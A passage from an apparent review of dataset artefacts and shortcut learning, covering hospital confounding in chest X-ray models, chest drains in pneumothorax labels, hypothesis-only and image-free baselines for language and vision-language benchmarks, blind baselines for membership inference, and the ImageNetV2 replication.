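| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' scans had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, far above its AUC at either hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking at the images, gives 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other scans, so the AUC of this ranking is about (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86.

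The rest of the 0.931 AUC came from pairs of scans from different hospitals. If one scan with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH is about 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%. Given its scores within each hospital, the network could only reach 0.931 by ranking nearly all of these pairs correctly. Training on scans from both hospitals had hardly changed how well it found pneumonia within either one.

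The score of 0.815 was the best result in Indiana, so the fall from 0.931 shows that the pooled test was a poor guide to performance there, rather than that the model failed at a new site. It's unclear whether training on both hospitals helped, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in each group. The middle column below follows from the formula for a cue with two values.

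| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The stronger the link, the better the network appeared to perform on new scans from the same hospitals. In Indiana the balanced group gave the highest score, but each score there is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much the link harmed the network's performance elsewhere.

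Another network identified which hospital a scan came from for more than 99.9% of the scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The side markers were an especially strong clue, but most regions of an NIH scan were enough on their own to identify its source.

Using scans from a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could perfectly distinguish portable scans taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards, and pneumonia was more common in the inpatient scans (41.1%) than in the emergency scans (32.8%). The researchers later noticed that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency scans with black and white reversed.

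### Adding only cancers

Both of the larger hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study supplied scans with and without pneumonia. Recent work on mammograms suggests that pooling can do more harm when the added images all have the same label.

Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers added biopsy-confirmed cancers from two outside collections to the Newfoundland and Labrador Breast Screening Dataset. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a frozen encoder pretrained on mammograms. With the local data alone, the AUC was 0.737. Every combination with outside cancers lowered it to between 0.620 and 0.644, and adding more sources lowered it further.

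A classifier could identify which dataset an examination came from almost perfectly, even though the researchers had prepared all the images in the same way. During training, any trace of an outside collection was therefore evidence of cancer. Local test images had no such trace, so learning to recognise it could not help the classifier on them and may have hurt. The outside cancers may also have looked different from those that screening finds. Adding cancer-free images from the same outside collections would help to separate these explanations, because the source would no longer reveal the label.

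Class proportions can differ greatly between sources even when every source supplies both classes. Another team combined 120,112 American breast examinations, 2.9% with cancer, with 16,693 British ones, 34% with cancer. Predicting cancer from the country alone would give an AUC of about 0.77, higher than the Newfoundland classifier achieved with the images. The team treated the dataset as a possible shortcut and balanced the sources to reduce the risk.

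### Labels taken from reports

Few hospitals can pay radiologists to relabel 100,000 scans, so the makers of large collections usually extract the labels from the radiologists' original reports. For the NIH scans, a program analysed the grammar of each sentence and applied handwritten rules. For the Mount Sinai scans, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program on the words and two-word phrases in them. For the Indiana scans, people read the reports and assigned the labels.

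These methods do not all use the same criteria for "pneumonia". The Mount Sinai program counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which the researchers consider more liberal than the labelling elsewhere. This probably explains part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%. Another part reflects a real difference in how common pneumonia was, because most of the Mount Sinai scans were portable ones of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Whatever the cause of the gap, recognising the hospital helped a network predict the label.

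Programs that label scans from the text of reports can also make mistakes. Zech and colleagues had too few examples of hernia to train on, so they marked a scan as positive whenever the word "hernia" appeared in its report. Taken literally, that rule would also mark a scan as positive if its report said "no hernia".

Software that extracts labels from radiology reports will copy the radiologists' mistakes, even if it reads the reports perfectly. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a search through 20,000 chest X-ray studies for collapsed lungs missing from the reports. Software picked out suspicious cases, and a radiologist confirmed nine. There may have been more, since the radiologist checked only the cases the software had picked out. In a dataset labelled from the reports, all nine would be labelled as having no collapsed lung, and a model that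 correctly detected them would be marked wrong.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A correct report can also produce a misleading label. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. They then take more X-rays to check on the lung, and the reports on those scans still mention the pneumothorax. As a result, many of the scans labelled "pneumothorax" in the dataset come from patients whose doctors have already found and treated it.

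*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax scans it examined showed a chest drain, and that a network did far worse on the scans without one than its overall score suggested. Patients without a drain are the ones who most need a diagnosis.

The overall AUC can hide this. If all the pneumothorax cases are compared with the same scans without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for cases with and without drains, weighted by the number of each. Suppose three quarters of the cases have drains, and a model scores 0.95 on those and 0.70 on the rest. Its overall AUC is then 0.89, which looks respectable even though the model is poor at finding untreated cases.

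*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the drain result on the NIH scans. The NIH collection has no drain labels, so the researchers searched the reports of another collection for terms such as "chest tube", trained a network to recognise drains there, and ran it on the NIH scans. This is practical but slightly circular, because the network might use the collapsed lung as a clue to the drain. Labels from people who had looked at the scans would avoid this problem.

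Chest drains are also much easier to recognise than many collapsed lungs. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, a network detected standard drains with an AUC of 0.977 and thinner ones with an AUC of 0.987. The paper's pneumothorax model performed about as well on scans without drains as on the whole test set, so a model can detect pneumothorax without relying on drains.

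Newer work tries to remove or control the influence of chest drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a pneumothorax model that raised too many of its false alarms on scans with drains. These scans made up 40% of false alarms at first and 19% after a correction, compared with the 16% expected if drains had no influence. The corrected model had a sensitivity of about 60% overall and 68% on scans without drains, so its sensitivity must have been lower on scans with drains. This reverses the usual pattern, perhaps because a treated lung has partly re-expanded and the remaining air is harder to see.

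*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) selected training scans so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. A model that predicted pneumothorax from drains alone would therefore be right 75% of the time in training, which let the researchers study the shortcut at a known strength.

### Beer, beans and knees

Researchers can sometimes expose hidden cues by training a model to predict something that should not be predictable from the images. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained ResNet18 to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, using knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

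Neural networks have predicted from knee X-rays whether patients drink beer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, attributes such results to differences in equipment and to markers of the clinic where the patient was scanned. If people near one clinic drink less beer, a network that recognises the clinic can better guess whether a patient drinks it. Networks could also predict the year of the X-ray. Attempts to remove the clues had little success because the networks used others instead, much as the COVID-19 networks seem to have done after cropping.

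This is a negative control, like Kilgallen and colleagues' meaningless picture categories, but it is less strict. Beer drinking could be related to sex, age or weight, which may affect how a knee looks, so the 0.73 may not come entirely from artefacts. Still, the result shows that a network can predict a trait fairly well from images that contain no direct sign of it. If the same network were trained to predict a disease and scored 0.73, the score alone would not show that the disease is visible in the knee.

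The result does not show that networks trained to find arthritis in these X-rays rely on clues to the clinic or scanner. Arthritis visibly changes the joint, which gives a network a better signal to learn.

### When a second hospital is not enough

Testing a network at another hospital would expose many of these cues, but not those that both hospitals share. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that detects drains could pass the test and still miss collapsed lungs that haven't been treated. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scans, which a network could learn to associate with pneumonia.

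DeGrave and colleagues found that men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 scans than of the other scans in both Dataset I and Dataset II, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher. Some of the performance on outside data, where the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, could therefore come from recognising sex. But by the formula for a two-valued cue, sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54 in either dataset.

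The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed on outside data. When they trained another kind of network to make negative scans look positive, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so the scans also contained real signs to learn.

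A network that has learned no shortcut can also score lower at a new hospital if the cases there are harder to recognise. The GitHub scans came mostly from publications, which tend to show clear cases. The Spanish labels were based on laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether this explained the fall by counting Spanish scans as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19. The Dataset II network's AUC on outside data rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.973 on data from its own sources, so the difference in cases explains little of the fall.

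In the data Zech and colleagues used, all the Indiana patients were outpatients, most of the Mount Sinai patients were not, and pneumonia was labelled differently in each collection. A model can even score higher at a new hospital, for instance if it learned from error-prone labels and the new test set contains only clear cases picked by a physician. Comparing patients of similar age and severity would remove some of these differences, but only if the hospitals had recorded those details, which Zech and colleagues lacked.

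## Question and text datasets: answers that can be guessed without the input

Written questions can also contain artefacts, which come from the writer's habits, the template that a program filled in, or the year of writing. Researchers can often look for these artefacts with nuisance-only tests, which here withhold the first sentence, the picture or the language model.

### Judging a pair of sentences from the second one

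In natural language inference, a model classifies the relationship between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. For two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), online workers each received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

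Every premise therefore appears with all three labels, so the label can't be guessed from the premise alone. But it may be possible to guess it from the hypothesis, because the worker who wrote the hypothesis already knew the label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only their words and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, and for 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 34% to 36% of pairs.

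Certain words in a hypothesis helped predict its label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses often had general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers seem to have used in place of specific ones like "dog", "guitar" or "beach". Neutral hypotheses added details missing from the premise, with words like "tall", "sad" and "because". They also tended to be longer, and half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

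The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors." But even the words most strongly associated with a label were fairly rare, so the 67.0% accuracy must come from many small writing habits.

To see how this affected models that read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used only the same clues as the classifier would score 0% on the hard pairs, so this one also used the premise. Gururangan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models rely heavily on artefacts. That is likely, but some hard pairs may be harder to judge for other reasons.

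*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' hypotheses contain similar patterns.

Many designers now run the hypothesis-only test before releasing a dataset, but a low score can be hard to interpret. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models given only the hypothesis had F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer scores only 16.7%, so a score below 33.3% may just mean that the model favoured one label. The models were also general-purpose, and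 a model has to train on a dataset's own hypotheses to learn the habits of its writers.

The hypothesis-only score should also be compared with the score on both sentences. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers spent three rounds trying to write hypotheses that a model would misjudge. In the third round, a model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 41.5%, far below the 67.0% on SNLI. But the same kind of model scored 43.0% with both sentences, so adding the premise raised the score by only 1.5 points.

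### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. In a blind test, researchers give the model the question without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports blind accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions in many subjects.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Models that aren't told an image is missing often describe one anyway, including details such as the number on a licence plate.

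The 70–80% figure exaggerates how much the text reveals, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions would still score about 50% by tossing a coin, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy. Results also vary widely around the average. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (32%) without seeing the images and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 percentage points. This contradicts a stronger claim in *Mirage*, that blind accuracy was greater than the gain from images for every model and benchmark.

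In a more convincing experiment, they trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model was older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

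Yes-or-no questions about X-rays can be even easier to guess without the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 such questions, whose correct answers came mainly from radiology reports. A medical language model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that received the X-ray.

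The text-only model answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present, without using any information about the patients. It therefore scored 91.8% on 452 questions where "yes" was always correct, but 46.4% on 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers.

Lotfinia and colleagues also kept the question but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the opposite answer was correct. Three vision-language models changed about half of their originally correct answers. When the correct answer was the same for both patients, they changed only about a quarter. These models therefore use the image, but not reliably. One medical model answered "yes" regardless of the image.

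Swapping the image reveals more than removing it, because a model may behave differently without one. One of the three models declined to answer any question about a finding without an X-ray, so its blind score could not show what it normally relied on. The prompt's wording matters too, since Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They think this stops the model from using hidden patterns in the benchmark, but it may just make the model more hesitant.

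### Patterns, knowledge and memory

A model can answer a question correctly without the image because it has learned a pattern in the benchmark's answers, because it has learned enough about the subject, or because its training data included the question and its answer. Only the first is an artefact in the sense used here. Extreme cases are easy to recognise. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a five-option task whose options followed a fixed layout.

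Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to measure patterns in a benchmark separately from a model's prior knowledge. They divide the benchmark's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and correct answers of four, and test it on the fifth without images. They repeat this for each part. The model's improvement over its score before training measures how much it learned from the benchmark.

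| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms filmed on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (objects in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use question templates, and their answers follow simple patterns. In VSI-Bench questions about how many of an object there are, the answer is "2" more than half the time. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of 42.

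A model can learn such patterns without being trained on the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a vision-language model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the extra training barely improved its use of the videos.

On MMMU's multiple-choice questions, by contrast, training on the other questions hardly helped the smaller language model, which gained 5.4 points in plain accuracy. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's success mostly to knowledge, but their method can't distinguish knowledge from memorised questions, because a model acquires both before the extra training starts.

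Medical knowledge probably explains how models can answer many medical questions without seeing the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from two medical journals. Each question describes a patient as well as showing an image. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one journal's questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other's. A doctor might also name the disease from a good description. That is a legitimate way to answer, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well a model reads medical images.

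The next result is harder to attribute to knowledge. Gu and colleagues picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image, some of which asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the image, compared with 20% by chance. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy fell to 20%.

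The original wrong options had therefore helped GPT-5. Exam writers may choose wrong options in a way that makes the right one stand out, or GPT-5 may have recognised the whole set of options from an online copy of the question. Reordering the options lowered its score to 32.0%, which fits memorisation, but the difference is only ten questions. Testing it on questions written after its training would help to distinguish between these explanations.

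### Telling old texts from new ones

Researchers have also tried to determine directly whether a model was trained on a particular text, a task called membership inference. It could help an author prove that a company used a book, or a researcher check whether a benchmark has leaked. Most methods rely on a model being slightly better at predicting texts from its training data. Testing a method requires texts that were in the training data, called members, and texts that were not, called non-members.

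Developers often keep their training data secret, so many researchers have used dates to choose which texts to treat as members of the training data and which as non-members. WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 or later as non-members. A model trained in between could have been trained only on the first group. But old and new articles also differ in topic, so researchers can tell them apart without using the model.

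Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used eight datasets to test whether they could guess which texts were in a language model's training data (the "members") without using the model. On WikiMIA, they first guessed that a text was a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. This rule found 52.3% of the members while wrongly accepting 5% of the non-members. A classifier based only on which words a text contained found 94.7% of the members. The best published method that used the language model found 43.2%.

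| Dataset | Measure | Best method using the model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
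| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |

The blind method leads by less than one point in three of the eight rows, but a tie would count just as much against the published methods. Their scores on these datasets are no evidence that they detected anything about the model's training, though the results don't prove that they detected dates.

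Some of the datasets came from careful attempts to avoid this problem. For the Gutenberg books, the researchers matched members and non-members by year of publication. But Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had added the non-members to its site later, when the links in its introductory notes ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even with the notes removed, a blind method could find 16.6% of the members from the text of the books. Narrowing the time gap to one month also left clues. Papers posted to arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times more likely to mention GPT-4, released that month, than papers from February.

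LAION-MI had a processing artefact because its non-members were captions machine-translated into English from other languages. A few of the members' captions contained Russian letters, which were much rarer in the translated captions, or an unusual space character that the translation program could not produce. These characters identified some members almost with certainty, even though the two groups looked alike on average. *FiMMIA* (2025) found LAION-MI mostly free of differences between the groups, perhaps because it used broader measures, but found severe differences in most of the newer datasets it examined.

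### Letting chance decide which texts a model sees

A random split solves this problem because it determines the labels. A text is a member only because chance put it in the training set, so the split works as randomised collection and a text's date no longer predicts its label. Random splits did not expose the artefacts in plant photographs or brain recordings because those items were labelled before the data were split.

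Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, used models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with its own test set. Five methods had AUCs below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), one method had an AUC of almost 0.7 on WikiMIA but only about 0.5 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile's random split.

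Even a random split can produce two sets that differ systematically if developers process one side differently afterwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that this happens when developers remove duplicates only from the training set. If two copies of a document land in the training set, one is removed, but if both land in the test set, both stay. Removing test documents that resemble training documents doesn't fix this, because it still treats the two sides differently. The paper cites a case in which a blind classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on data prepared this way.

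Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting texts according to when they were used in training. Pythia's developers had deduplicated and shuffled the training data, and they saved copies of each model during training. For a copy saved partway through, the texts already used are members and the texts not yet used are non-members, so the shuffle assigned texts to the two groups at random. Four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published methods that used the models scored about the same, between 0.487 and 0.513.

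Each of these figures is uncertain by about 0.025 either way, so a very weak signal could have been missed. Any signal is also likely to be weak, because language models are usually trained on each text only about once, and new texts rarely have no wording in common with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's Wikipedia test articles also appeared in its training data.

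Better methods can detect more. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports success with a method that trains many additional models for comparison, though its AUC stays below 0.7 in practical settings. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that detection can work by combining evidence from many documents.

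If no random split exists, researchers can try to match the groups afterwards and check the result with a blind test. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. Its blind word-based classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50, while the best methods that used the model averaged 0.68. Much of that success came from curated maths problems. On ordinary pre-training text, the best simple method averaged 0.59. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best methods had beaten chance.

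The blind score of 0.50 is reassuring, but it covers only the words in a text. Das and colleagues' LAION-MI result shows that a few items can be easy to identify even when the groups match on average.

### Removing the questions that are easy to guess

When blind models score well on a dataset, its designers often delete the questions those models get right. An early version of this idea, in *SWAG* (2018), kept the questions but replaced wrong answers that a classifier could easily reject. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) introduced AFLite, which repeatedly trains simple classifiers on part of a dataset and removes the items they predict most reliably. Filtering SNLI this way lowered the best model's score by 30 points. Models trained on the filtered data did better on test sets from other sources, so the method had removed some real shortcuts.

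MMStar is a more recent success. Its makers excluded questions that language models could answer without the image. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on it with and without images. On 20.2% of the 1,500 questions, the models were no more accurate with the image. But on more than half of these questions, all three models were wrong both times. By shuffling the no-image results among the questions, Degtiarev and colleagues estimated that chance alone would give 17.0%. All three models answered correctly without the image on only 26 questions.

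Filtering also removes good questions that a model happened to guess. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images, which removed 77.0% of the microscopy benchmark. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so luck could account for much of what they removed. Using more models makes this worse. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 46.1% of questions correctly without images. Five random guessers would manage 76% if every question had four options, so for multiple-choice questions such a count is weak evidence of anything beyond luck.

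The remaining questions are also unfair to the models used for filtering. On the filtered microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so whenever the image didn't change its answer, it was wrong again. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those of models that weren't used for filtering. They still treat the filtered benchmark as a fair comparison among the three models that were used, whose ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks after filtering. But a model that guesses well causes more questions to be removed, including questions it could also have answered by looking at the image. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a similar bias in language tests,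 where most models dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model.

Gururangan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" creates a new clue, because the word then appears mostly in the other two classes. Deletion can also remove useful examples, such as those that test whether a model knows that a dog is an animal. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can eliminate whole skills from a test because the model used for filtering already has them.

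Comparing a filter with random deletion helps show whether the filter did anything useful. Brown and colleagues used handwritten rules targeting predictable answers to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The score of a model they had trained on the benchmark's templates fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the rules removed 86% of one type of question about directions and only 2% of an easier type, so the filtered benchmark tests a different mix of skills.

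Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing clues across the labels instead of deleting them. Brown and colleagues give the example of VQA v2, which pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it can't score above 50% if every question has such a pair. Pairing takes more work than filtering because someone has to find the second picture.

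## New test photographs for ImageNet: what a second collection shows

Filtering and pairing both start from an existing benchmark. A more expensive option is to collect a new test set and run the old models on it. Two teams did this for ImageNet in 2019. One repeated the original procedure as closely as it could, while the other randomly assigned how people should photograph each object. Models scored much lower on both new sets than on the original, but for partly different reasons.

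### How photographs got into ImageNet

The ImageNet team took class labels from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered them in several image search engines to find pictures. When a search returned too few pictures, they added a word from a broader class or translated the label into languages such as Chinese and Spanish.

Many search results were irrelevant, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check them. Each worker saw a grid of pictures with a class name and its definition, and selected the pictures that matched. A picture entered the dataset if enough workers selected it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, define a picture's selection frequency as the share of workers who accept its proposed label. When they had workers judge ImageNet pictures again,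 African elephants tended to score between 80% and 100%. The class "nail" (the metal fastener) scored much lower because workers often confused it with fingernails.

The workers only confirmed a label someone else had proposed, and their instructions told them to ignore other objects in the picture. As a result, many pictures with several objects have a label for only one of them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined 2,156 such pictures. In 650 of them, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) adds that a few pairs of classes are practically identical. In both situations, a model can be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

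Researchers usually test on the dataset's 50,000 validation pictures, because the ImageNet team never released the labels of the official test set. The validation pictures came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while the training pictures came from several search engines.

### Repeating the procedure

Recht and colleagues collected ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new pictures with ten for each class. They searched Flickr for the same WordNet names, mostly among pictures from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, because the good pictures from earlier years might already be in ImageNet. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking might use a model trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such models recognise. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

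Mechanical Turk workers then judged the candidates in grids of 48, following nearly the same instructions as in the original collection. Each grid also held at least six of ImageNet's own validation pictures, so the same workers rated old and new pictures. At least ten workers saw each grid.

For every class, Recht and colleagues divided the old pictures into five bands of selection frequency and drew new pictures in the same proportions. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new ones came from that band. Finally, they looked through every picture themselves and replaced unsuitable ones. These replacements raised a ResNet50's accuracy on the set by about four points.

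The table shows accuracies measured in 2019:

| Model | Original pictures | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 (2014) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vector classifier | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

With 10,000 pictures, chance could move each new score by only about one point. Reshuffling the old data did not reveal the drop. When Recht and colleagues tested ResNet50 on five sets of pictures held back from the training data, the right label was among its top five predictions 92.6% of the time, about the same as on the validation pictures. On ImageNetV2, the figure was 84.7%.

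One suspect was overuse of the validation pictures. Developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same 50,000 pictures, so some of the apparent progress might have applied only to those. Newer models should then have lost more than older ones, but the ranking hardly changed, and the accuracies of the neural networks lay close to a straight line:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

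Because the slope is above 1, each point of accuracy gained on the old pictures corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues note that this does not rule out an equal drop in accuracy for all models.

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, drawing 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. They also trained networks to tell the old test pictures from the new ones, much as in Name That Dataset, and the best network was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It trained on only 3,200 pictures, so it could have missed a subtle difference, but the two sets evidently don't differ as obviously as web datasets do. Nine students labelled the pictures that were hardest for the models and did about equally well on both sets.

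For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. They made two more test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for choosing pictures:

| Rule for choosing new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
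| Take the ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, even though the pictures in all three sets had correct labels. Workers accepted the ImageNetV2 pictures slightly more often than the original ones, which had an average selection frequency of 71%, so it is puzzling that models were much less accurate on the ImageNetV2 pictures.

### Ten votes are a noisy measurement

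*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would accept a label. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the errors don't cancel out when researchers use the estimates to choose pictures.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose 90% of workers would accept the label of a clear picture, and 60% that of an unclear one. The original pictures have already been filtered once, so 80% of them are clear, compared with only 20% of the new candidates. Ten workers judge each picture, and the researchers want to match original pictures that got exactly eight votes with new ones that got eight.

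A clear picture gets exactly eight votes with probability 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 19.4%, where 45 is the number of ways to pick the two workers who reject it. For an unclear picture, the probability is 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² = 12.1%. Starting with 1,000 pictures of each origin gives these results:

| Pictures with eight votes | Original | New |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 155 | 39 |
| Unclear | 24 | 97 |
| True selection frequency | 86% | 69% |
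| Accuracy of a model that gets 85% of clear and 50% of unclear pictures right | 80% | 60% |

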